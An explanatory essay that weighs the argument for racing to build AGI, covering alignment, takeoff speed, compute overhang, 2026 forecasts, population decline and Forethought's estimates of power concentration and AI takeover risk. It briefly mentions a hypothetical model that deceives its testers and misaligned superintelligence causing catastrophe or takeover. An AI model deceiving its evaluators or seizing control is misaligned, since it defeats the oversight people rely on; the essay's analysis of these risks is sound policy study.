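# Can the claim that the current generation is best placed to build AGI justify racing to build it?

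## What is the argument for building AGI as soon as possible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Several companies are trying to build it, but none has a dependable way to make sure it would do what they want. Many people who worry about this conclude that developers should slow down until they have one. Some instead argue that if nobody is going to solve the problem before AGI is built, humanity should build it as early as possible, because today's people, companies and institutions will handle it better than later ones.

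AI progress would probably continue past AGI, so people who argue for early AGI are usually also arguing for early superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and thought progress would likely continue from there. The period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence is called the takeoff. It may be slow enough for people to study each system before the next one arrives, or too fast for that.

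Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. A programmer can check the work of a weaker system, but it is much less clear how she could check one that understands the task better than she does. Altman wrote that his company would need new alignment techniques as its models grew more powerful, and tests to show when the existing techniques were failing. He also wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and others say more bluntly that in the worst case everyone would die.

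Racing here means developing AGI faster than one otherwise would in order to get there before a rival or by a certain date. A company is racing if it cuts its testing from three months to three weeks because a competitor is about to release something, but not if it moves quickly because its research is going well.

### How near AGI is

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, but the forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought theirs sharply forward on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In their previous forecasts, even the most bullish of them gave only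 even odds of this happening before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

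The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. It surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) and members of the public in April and May 2026. It defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

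The two groups' dates differ partly because their definitions do, since AI could replace the researchers at an AI company well before it could beat top professionals in every other office job at a tolerable price. The panel also answered half a year before METR's estimate appeared. The recent record favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. One of those leaders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is likely if existing trends continue for only another year or two. In *Orienting to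 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow progress.

What "build AGI as soon as possible" means in practice depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If it would arrive in 2027 or 2028, the current generation will build it unless somebody stops them, so the argument is mostly against slowing down. If it would arrive around 2050, the argument is for bringing it forward by two decades, which is a far more ambitious proposal.

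### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build AGI at some point, or someone should.
2. Waiting will not bring a solution to alignment.
3. The current generation would handle AGI better than later ones.
4. Going faster keeps AGI in the current generation's hands without destroying what makes that generation better.

Conclusion: humanity should build AGI as soon as possible.

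The case for building AGI as soon as possible needs all four premises. A reader who rejects premise 1 can say that humanity should never build AGI. One who rejects premise 2 can say that developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Without premise 3, there is no harm in leaving AGI to people in 2050 or 2100. A reader who accepts the first three but doubts premise 4 can hold that today's developers should build AGI at whatever pace lets them do it well.

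Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that many at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and the takeoff was then slow, a passage readers discussed under the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), argues that, for people now alive, getting superintelligence sooner is often worth even a high probability of catastrophe. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that now may be the best chance humanity ever gets, and that a pause would probably end in an "AI winter", a long slump in investment and progress.

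None of the three defends all four premises in just this form. Bostrom's main subject is timing, and he says outright that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when AGI arrives. wolajacy is arguing against a pause more than for extra speed. The fullest step-by-step version comes from two outsiders who do not entirely believe it: Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to write down OpenAI's reasoning so well that Altman would recognise it as his own. Altman's position may also have moved. When Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, Altman responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

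### "Will be built" and "should be built"

Premise 1 combines a prediction with a value judgement, and people often hold both. Altman, for example, wrote that he did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI's development forever.

If the prediction is right and someone will build AGI regardless, the only open questions are who will build it and when. A developer who abstains would only change who builds it.

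The value judgement rests on what superintelligence could do for people. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and that a superintelligence working on medicine might prevent many of these deaths. He therefore rejects the comparison of AGI with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is perfectly safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so, with the risk growing a little each month. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction.

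Opponents of racing can accept this half of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, yet in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They think the choice is between rushing ahead, which they expect to kill everyone, and taking the time to build such minds properly.

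### Two readings of "unsolved"

Whether taking time would help depends on what people mean when they say that alignment will stay unsolved.

They may mean that no further progress is possible. Suppose that launching AGI today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The risk will then still be 20% in ten years, and waiting will let people die of ordinary causes without making the launch any safer. Anyone prepared to launch at some point should therefore launch now. In Bostrom's models, an early launch is indeed usually best when safety work makes slow progress. But if the starting risk is extremely high and progress is close to nil, it is best never to launch. Someone who believes that alignment is hopeless therefore has to estimate the risk of catastrophe before drawing any conclusion about speed.

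Or they may mean that progress is possible but will remain incomplete. Suppose that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The 20% risk then falls to about 7% after ten years and never reaches zero. Alignment is still "unsolved" in 2036, but waiting has removed nearly two thirds of the risk. The question is then whether that reduction was worth ten years of delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes roughly this view but reaches the opposite conclusion from the racers. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants developers to pause as soon as possible so that governments can negotiate for those years.

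Someone can believe in progress and still think waiting is useless if they believe safety knowledge comes from building more capable models. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Hadshar and Lintz use this as a step in their reconstruction, where most of the useful safety research may have to happen during the takeoff, on very powerful systems, so a month of research then would be worth more than a month now. If so, researchers who work only with today's models for ten years will learn less than the figures above assume.

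"Waiting will not bring a solution to alignment" could mean any of these positions, and they recommend different things. A person who says it should be asked which one they mean.

### Rivals and successors

Premise 3, the best-placed claim, is that today's people and institutions would handle building AGI better than those who would build it later. "Generation" here refers to the companies that now build the most capable models, the people who run them, the governments that oversee them and the public that lives with the results, rather than to an age group. Much of this can change within ten years.

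People often defend the claim by comparing parties who might build AGI at about the same time, such as an American company and a Chinese one, or a cautious company and a careless one. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But the claim itself compares the builders of 2027 with the builders of 2047, whoever and wherever they are.

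People who fear rivals and people who fear successors have reason to object to different slowdowns. Suppose every developer in the world agreed to stop for twenty years and did so. No one would gain a lead, so a person who fears only rivals would have no reason to object. A person who fears successors would have a strong reason to, because other people would be in charge when work resumed. Now suppose only American companies stopped, for one year. Hardly anyone would have retired by the end of it, so the worry about successors would barely apply, but a rival might have taken the lead.

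The comparison with rivals does not determine how fast to build AI, either. Amodei writes in the same essay that building AI too fast is reckless, and he calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Hadshar and Lintz offer several reasons for preferring today's builders to later ones. When they wrote in 2023, only a handful of companies, all Western, worked at the frontier, which ought to make it easier for them to agree on safety measures. Most of these companies acknowledged the risks of AI and supported safety research. The work also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. Even in a careful account like this one, it can be hard to separate the comparison with successors from the comparison with rivals. Hadshar and Lintz contrast the current leaders with the companies and states that would replace them if they slowed down, and these are both successors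 and rivals.

Katja Grace (2026) describes the same claim in *Live disagreements with people around me*, where she is puzzled by people who fear that a halt to AI development might last forever. She writes that they seem to think today's society is so much more capable of acting on its purposes than future society will be that keeping power in present hands is worth huge sacrifices. Bostrom's heart patient should similarly consider "whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available at some point", and someone who accepts premise 3 expects later surgeons to be worse.

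### From "best placed" to "should hurry"

Even if they are worse, it does not follow that the present surgeon should rush. Suppose the best surgeon in a hospital loses 2 patients in every 100, and the colleague who takes over from her next month loses 5. A patient who can safely wait a month should still choose her. But suppose her only free slot before she leaves is at the end of a full day, she would have to skip a scan and finish in half the usual time, and she loses 8 in 100 when she works like that. The patient should then wait for the colleague, even though the colleague is the worse surgeon.

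The surgeon loses 2 patients in 100 when she operates at her own pace. Premise 3 compares that rate with the colleague's 5 in 100, but premise 4 has to establish that her rate stays below 5 when she hurries. Her rate might rise only to 3 in 100, in which case the patient should take the slot. The same would apply to AGI if hurrying made today's developers only slightly less careful.

Premise 4 also assumes that hurrying achieves something. If the surgeon is not leaving next month, the patient gains nothing from rushing the operation. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are right, today's developers will build AGI within a couple of years at their current pace. Speeding up would then do little to keep their successors from building it first, though it might still keep a rival from doing so.

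How strong premise 4 must be depends on what someone means by "as soon as possible". wolajacy's case against a pause requires only that developers can be careful enough at roughly their present pace, while a case for racing requires that they stay careful at a faster one. For many of the situations he models, Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is technically ready, then pausing briefly before deploying it in full ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). For that to work, developers must be able to stop after hurrying to that point.

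## Is AGI safer if it arrives while few companies can build it?

Sam Altman wanted AGI early largely because he wanted a slow takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Little time before AGI, more time during takeoff (Altman's preference) | Little time at either stage |
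| AGI late | Plenty of time at both stages | Plenty of time before AGI, then a rush |

Hadshar and Lintz accept that, in the abstract, a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be better than Altman's preference. Their reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning depends on the claim that nobody can count on getting that combination, because the longer AGI takes to arrive, the faster the takeoff will probably be. On this view, the reason to race is to have more time after AGI arrives, even though racing leaves less time before it.

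### Why a slow takeoff would be safer

In a slow takeoff, governments have time to write rules for dangers they have observed, and companies that would never have stopped over a hypothetical risk may agree to stop once the risk is plain.

Hadshar and Lintz also want the takeoff to be continuous, meaning that AI improves in small steps, because researchers may need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. For instance, researchers could use GPT-5 to align GPT-6. That might work if GPT-6 is slightly more capable, but if it is vastly more capable, GPT-5 may be no better than a person at checking its work. Small steps would help with this even if they came quickly.

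A drawback of a slow takeoff is that other companies have time to catch up, so more of them end up with powerful systems. Hadshar and Lintz reply that if AGI comes early, today's leading companies will probably still be ahead.

Many people who want to delay AGI would also welcome a slow takeoff, but they disagree with Altman about whether hurrying would produce one.

### Why early AGI might bring one

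One argument for building AGI while few companies can is that a small group can agree to slow down more easily than a large one. If three companies lead the field and one finds that its new model can deceive its testers, their chief executives could agree within a week to stop. With thirty companies in six countries, any one of them could spoil the agreement. Hadshar and Lintz expected the number of companies to grow as profits rose, building AI got cheaper, laggards caught up and employees left to start rivals. They also thought that the leaders of 2023 might be unusually cautious, but that later companies could be even more cautious if people came to understand the risks much better.

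The other part concerns overhang, a build-up of unused computing power or know-how that can make AI capability jump once someone uses it.

Suppose training and running the first AGI takes every chip its developer owns. To make the system much bigger or run many more copies, the developer has to buy more chips and build data centers for them, which takes months or years. The takeoff then can't go much faster than the construction, unless researchers find ways to do more with the same chips.

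Now suppose that nobody works on AGI for ten years while chips keep getting cheaper for other reasons. When the same company builds AGI, it needs only 1% of its chips. It can immediately use the other 99% as well, so AI may go from human level to far beyond it before anyone has studied a system in between.

A halt on large training runs could create an overhang, a build-up of improvements that no developer has yet used in a large run. If governments banned such runs for five years, chip makers would still improve their chips, companies would still build data centres for whatever the ban allowed, and researchers would still think of better training methods. When the ban ended or somebody broke it, a developer could use all of those improvements in a single run. Hadshar and Lintz conclude that slowing down might be more dangerous than carrying on, and that a leading company might do well to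 use up any existing overhang even if AGI then comes sooner.

Know-how can accumulate in the same way. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a cap on how capable a model can be after the first stage of training. Companies would have a strong incentive to keep improving their algorithms under the cap, and a spy or a leak could pass the unused improvements to someone who had not agreed to the cap. They think almost every way of slowing AI leaves some overhang. For example, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back.

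They still support the cap. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good, and there may be no burst if the limits last or companies lift them gradually. One commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post added that chip production might be easier to hold back than software, since it depends on a fragile supply chain and a few companies could slow it for everyone. A halt that also covered chips would leave much less unused computing power available when it ended.

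### Six months now for three months later

Another commenter roughly estimated the trade-off, assuming that better algorithms and better chips each account for about half of AI progress. If AI developers halt for six months while chip makers carry on, the developers return to six months' worth of better chips. That equals three months of ordinary AI progress, which they make almost at once. The halt therefore gives the world six extra months with today's AI and takes away three months with more capable AI.

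A developer who refuses to halt makes the opposite trade, giving up six months now to keep three later. If a month now is worth 1 and a later month is worth *v*, refusing is the better choice when 3*v* is greater than 6, so a later month must be worth more than twice as much as a month now. If the halt would have lost only one later month, *v* would have to be more than 6.

Hadshar and Lintz give reasons to think *v* is high: researchers could do safety work on very powerful systems, regulators tend to act on what already exists, and people learn to live with a technology by using it. Nobody has measured *v*, but the commenter who mentioned the chip supply chain guessed that a month of alignment research during takeoff is worth ten before it. At that rate the three later months would be worth 30 and the six earlier ones only 6, so refusing to halt would easily be the better choice.

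A halt looks like a good trade only if the months it saves fall in or near the takeoff. If takeoff is ten years away, a halt today mostly skips over three months of ordinary progress in the near future, when a month is worth about as much as it is now.

### Objections from 2023

In reply to Hadshar and Lintz, one commenter wrote, "Takeoff speeds are mostly a function of the technology, not company choices". OpenAI can bring AGI forward by spending more and working faster, but it has much less control over what happens once AI can do AI research. If such a system can improve itself within weeks, a developer that hurried will have lost months before AGI without getting a slower takeoff.

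A reply to this comment accepted the uncertainty but still argued for speed. It described two possible worlds. In one, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has no chance of surviving if companies accelerate and a 1% chance if they don't. In the other, overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

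The arithmetic is right, but the commenter assumed that patience gave almost no chance of survival in either world, so acceleration was almost certain to come out ahead. Someone who thinks twenty more years of safety work would raise the chance of survival to 60% in both worlds would reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. The calculation does show that the case for racing depends on overhang mattering a lot.

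Other readers of Altman's statement thought that building AGI sooner would increase overhang, not reduce it. If AGI arrived within a few years, they argued, companies would still be spending far less on chips than they could, so they could quickly multiply the computing power behind it. If AGI arrived after spending had levelled off, companies would have less room to add computing power.

Altman's defenders were instead talking about how cheaply anyone could run AGI after ten years of better chips. Early AGI can leave more room to increase spending even if delayed AGI would need less of it.

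### Few, visible and cautious?

The group of companies building the most advanced models is still small. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a major benchmark index, and over the previous two years OpenAI and then Anthropic had led the field. But Western companies are no longer the only developers of strong models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of theirs (the numbers that make up a trained system), so anybody with enough hardware can download and run them. An agreement among American companies alone would leave these developers out.

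Hadshar and Lintz also thought that building AI took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. That became less certain on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). Outsiders had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

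About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A data centre that large would be hard to hide from a government looking for it, but many more organisations could afford one than could afford the enormous sites now under construction. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines plans for international agreements, because some of them depend on inspectors being able to monitor every cluster big enough to matter. A reply points out that Anthropic's disclosure covers "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a rival that obtained the company's methods could presumably build a dangerous system with less hardware than those plans allow for.

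There is better evidence for caution. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published training data that they would normally keep from competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing rivals where his company stood. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's figures and said he was eager to work on common measures. These steps followed a September call by company heads for a slowdown, and they are roughly what Hadshar and Lintz hoped a small group of companies would do. But six weeks is a short delay, and the two companies do not yet agree on what a shared limit should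 measure.

### How much computing power is in reserve

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training runs would keep growing until 2026, when sites that each supply a single AI company with a gigawatt of power would be finished, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. The 30,000 chips in the example above draw about 40 megawatts, including their cooling and networking. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore use about 4% of a gigawatt site's power for 100 days.

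Companies use the other 96% to run experiments and serve customers, but they could move much of it to a single project if they had a strong enough reason, such as an AGI that could do valuable research. If AGI comes in the next year or two, its developer will probably be able to multiply the computing power behind it several times without building anything new. The readers who disagreed with Altman in 2023 seem right on this point.

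Someone who accepts the overhang argument could answer that developers should use the spare computing capacity now, while a jump in capability would still leave AI at a level people can manage. But larger training runs also bring AGI closer, and each new data center adds spare capacity again.

### The acceleration of 2026

If early AGI leads to a slow takeoff, we might hope to see AI improve steadily as AGI approaches. The most detailed evidence on this comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers measure its success by "loss", also called log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code.

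Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own systems. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

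Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but only a little over five months at the new one, so people would have far less time to understand one generation of models before facing the next.

The sevenfold change may not all reflect a change in how fast AI is becoming more capable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that there was little test data and that OpenAI split text into pieces differently for early and later models.

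Models improved a great deal during the years when loss hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, as Faisal reports from Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored only 137. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. So the sharp bend in the loss curve does not mean that capabilities were flat until February and then rose quickly.

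The acceleration may also have been a single catch-up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If that is right, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. It would also be a real case of an overhang causing a jump, much as Hadshar and Lintz feared. But hurrying did not prevent this overhang, which built up at a company that was trying to go fast the whole time.

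Capability scores give some support to the idea of separate one-off gains. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still being added to, observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index built from tests that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, although it did find acceleration in other measures. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of task.

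AI doing the research itself would turn a few one-off gains into a lasting acceleration. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may keep speeding up as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This weakens one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff from early AGI, which is a shortage of chips. A shortage slows a takeoff much less if AI can keep finding ways to do more with the chips a company already has.

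Faster progress also makes the trade worse. In the earlier example, a six-month halt lost three later months because developers skipped three months of progress at today's pace. Suppose that by then AI is improving seven times as fast. Developers would make the same progress in about 13 days, so refusing the halt gives up six months to save 13 days. A later month would have to be worth more than 14 of today's, and the commenter's guess of ten would no longer be enough. Seven is only an illustration, since loss is not the same as capability.

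A defender of racing has a good objection to that calculation. When AI does the research, more chips mean more AI researchers, so a stock of unused chips might speed up the entire takeoff, not just its first part. A halt would then lose much more than 13 days.

The 2026 figures cannot show whether a later takeoff would be even faster. It might well be if it began in 2036, after ten years of chip production and no frontier training. But if developers spent those ten years working at half their present speed, they would use most of the chips as they bought them, leaving far fewer unused at the end. Overhang is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid a long halt that ends abruptly than to avoid a slower pace.

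## Would a later generation be worse placed to build AGI?

A long halt would also leave AGI to other people, who, according to premise 3, would handle it worse than today's developers. Those who believe this mostly argue that investors may lose interest in AI, that a shrinking population may produce too few researchers, or that an army or an authoritarian state may be leading AI development by then.

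Only the political worry is directly about later generations handling AGI badly. If money or researchers run out, those generations may be unable to build AGI at all, which would be a great loss to anyone who wants it but would not make them careless.

### Investors may not come back

wolajacy argues that only two forces fundamentally push AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, which depends on the general progress of civilisation. The other is growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets. AI progress looks exponential at the moment, but wolajacy points to a chart on which the exponential disappears after an adjustment for spending.

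On this account, investors fund bigger models because the last ones impressed them, and the bigger models then attract more investors. A pause would break this cycle by leaving investors with no next model to look forward to. wolajacy thinks investors are easily scared off and that lost momentum would be hard to recover, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, after which AI would improve only as fast as chips got cheaper.

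Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, and each time it eventually returned, most recently on a far larger scale. Cheaper chips would also make it easier for a later generation to pay for a restart. Suppose the price of computing power halves every three years. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $1 billion in ten years and $100 million in twenty, so funding one would take much less enthusiasm. wolajacy could answer that AI companies now buy so many chips that a slump would slow Moore's law as well. That may be true, but it would also leave less unused computing power waiting at the end of a pause, and that overhang is what makes other people afraid of one.

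Anthropic's training runs were smaller than expected, which suggests that better methods matter too. Finding those methods cost money, but researchers can keep that knowledge through a slump.

The design of a pause also affects how much investment it would scare away. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading company stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research, on terms that suit its own teams. The company moves staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop. Irving was answering a different critic, but his plan would keep a skilled team together and give the company something to sell. Investors might still value the company less, but they would have much less reason to write off the whole industry than if governments banned large training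 runs for twenty years.

wolajacy's argument is therefore strongest against a long ban. Even there, it leads to AGI arriving late or not at all. To reach premise 3, wolajacy would also need a reason to think that the people who started again after a winter would take less care, and a crash might just as easily leave them with more patient investors.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to stall even without a deliberate pause. He says the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. But people are having fewer children, and he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline. If the economy shrinks with it, he says, innovation will "grind to a halt" and may not restart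 for many centuries.

To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson imagines that the economy grows at its usual rate for thirty years and then shrinks for ever. The shrinking economy still produces ideas, but over its entire future it produces only a finite amount. He asks how long an economy of the same size that kept growing would take to produce as much. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, the answer is

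*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves about every 60 years and *T* is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the pace people are used to, though the last 43 would be spread over centuries. The total is 92 years' worth if the average is 1.68 children, and 58 if it is 1.05. The median country still averages 2.0 children per woman, but South Korea and Hong Kong are below 0.8.

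Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out the theory of such a stall. In the simplest model that Jones (2022) presents in *The End of Economic Growth?*, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If population falls by 1% a year, growth of 1% this year becomes 0.99% next year and about 0.98% the year after. These ever smaller amounts add up to a finite total, so income per person rises towards a ceiling:

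*y*\* = *y*₀ × e^(*g*/*η*)

Here *y*₀ is today's income per person, *g* is today's growth rate and *η* is the rate at which population falls. If *g* and *η* are both 1%, the ceiling is *e* times today's income, or about 2.7 times. In a second model, each new idea is harder to find than the last, and the ceiling is only 1.6 to 1.9 times today's income. Living standards level off while the population slowly vanishes, a result Jones calls the "empty planet".

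In Jones's models, knowledge takes 85 to 250 years to get halfway to its ceiling, depending on the model. Those figures seem to be for a population that falls by only 0.5% a year. If it falls by 1% a year, his equations give roughly 50 to 100 years.

Hanson thought reaching human-level AI before the stall would be a challenge, and he warned that policies to slow AI would make it harder. Recent forecasts suggest there is more time to spare than he thought, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050. A twenty-year halt would take up perhaps a third of his lowest estimate of the time left before the stall. His argument counts against a halt lasting most of a century, or against any long halt if AGI is far harder than most people now expect.

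The stall is also uncertain. One reader replied to Hanson that better support for innovators could produce more innovation than today's even with a tenth as many people. Jones mentions that groups with high fertility may come to make up more of the population. Researchers would also keep using existing AI systems unless a halt took those out of use too. If these systems doubled what each person discovers, *g* in Jones's formula would double, and the ceiling would rise from e times today's income to e² times, or about 7.4 times.

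Jones does describe a case where a society can act too late. In a version of his model where people choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policies early enough gets a growing population and unending growth. If it waits too long, it can reach a point where even the best policies lead to the empty planet. But that deadline concerns fertility, and AGI affects it only if machines can take the place of the missing people.

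In all of these models, the people who live after the stall are richer and know more than people today, but there are fewer of them. The claim that they would do a worse job of building AGI therefore needs support from outside Jones's equations.

### Who would lead in 2045

The research group Forethought has tried to estimate how well things would go if AGI came early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

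If AGI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will almost certainly have built it. Most governments and industries will have barely adopted AI by then, and no binding international agreement will cover it. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead if it can make its own advanced chips. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Will puts the chance that the United States builds AGI first at 95% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045.

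The authors worry that a decisive Chinese lead could result in what they call extreme concentration of power, where fewer than twenty people control nearly all of the world's resources. They put the chance of this at around 50% if China gets such a lead. But an early American lead is also dangerous, because if AI improves very quickly, a few people in one company or government could seize power before anyone else could react. Mia puts the risk of such a coup in a dominant United States at about 22% in the 2027 world, 10% in the 2035 world and 7% in the 2045 world.

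Building AGI later would also have advantages. Safety researchers would have nearly two more decades to work, governments would have got used to AI, and science and philosophy would have advanced. But many people who worry about AI now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Today's methods may also be unusually safe, because models that learn from human writing pick up a good understanding of human values. Later developers might use methods without that benefit.

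Mia and Will each estimated rough probabilities based on these considerations. The estimates in each row below are conditional on AI not having taken over and on things having gone well in the rows above. Mia's figure comes first.

| Chance of... | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
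| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Those people thinking well and cooperating | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.3% |

(The note prints 14% for Mia's last total, but her four figures multiply to about 16%.)

Both authors' numbers give the best result in 2035. On these numbers, the people in charge eight years later would do better than the people in charge now, which contradicts premise 3. Only the 2045 column gives premise 3 any support.

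Even that support is weak once the risk of AI takeover is included. Forethought expects this risk to be lower at later dates. If the chance of avoiding takeover rose from 60% in 2027 to a little over 80% in 2045, the two dates would be equally good on Mia's figures. On Will's figures, almost any improvement in that chance would make 2045 the better date.

The authors put little weight on the numbers. They write that the same exercise on another day could easily have made 2027 look best, and that they had not fully appreciated how much China's chances would matter. A more basic problem for anyone considering a pause is that the note compares worlds where AGI turns out to be easy or hard to build, rather than worlds where people choose to build it sooner or later. If AGI arrives in 2045 because every improvement is difficult, the next improvements will probably be difficult too, and takeoff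 will be slow. If it arrives in 2045 because governments banned it for eighteen years, the technology is no harder than before, and an overhang could make takeoff faster.

China's chances would also depend on who paused. If only American companies stopped, China might be ahead long before 2045. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together temporarily. China could still build chip factories during a joint pause, so the American lead would not be preserved exactly, but neither country could overtake the other by training more advanced models.

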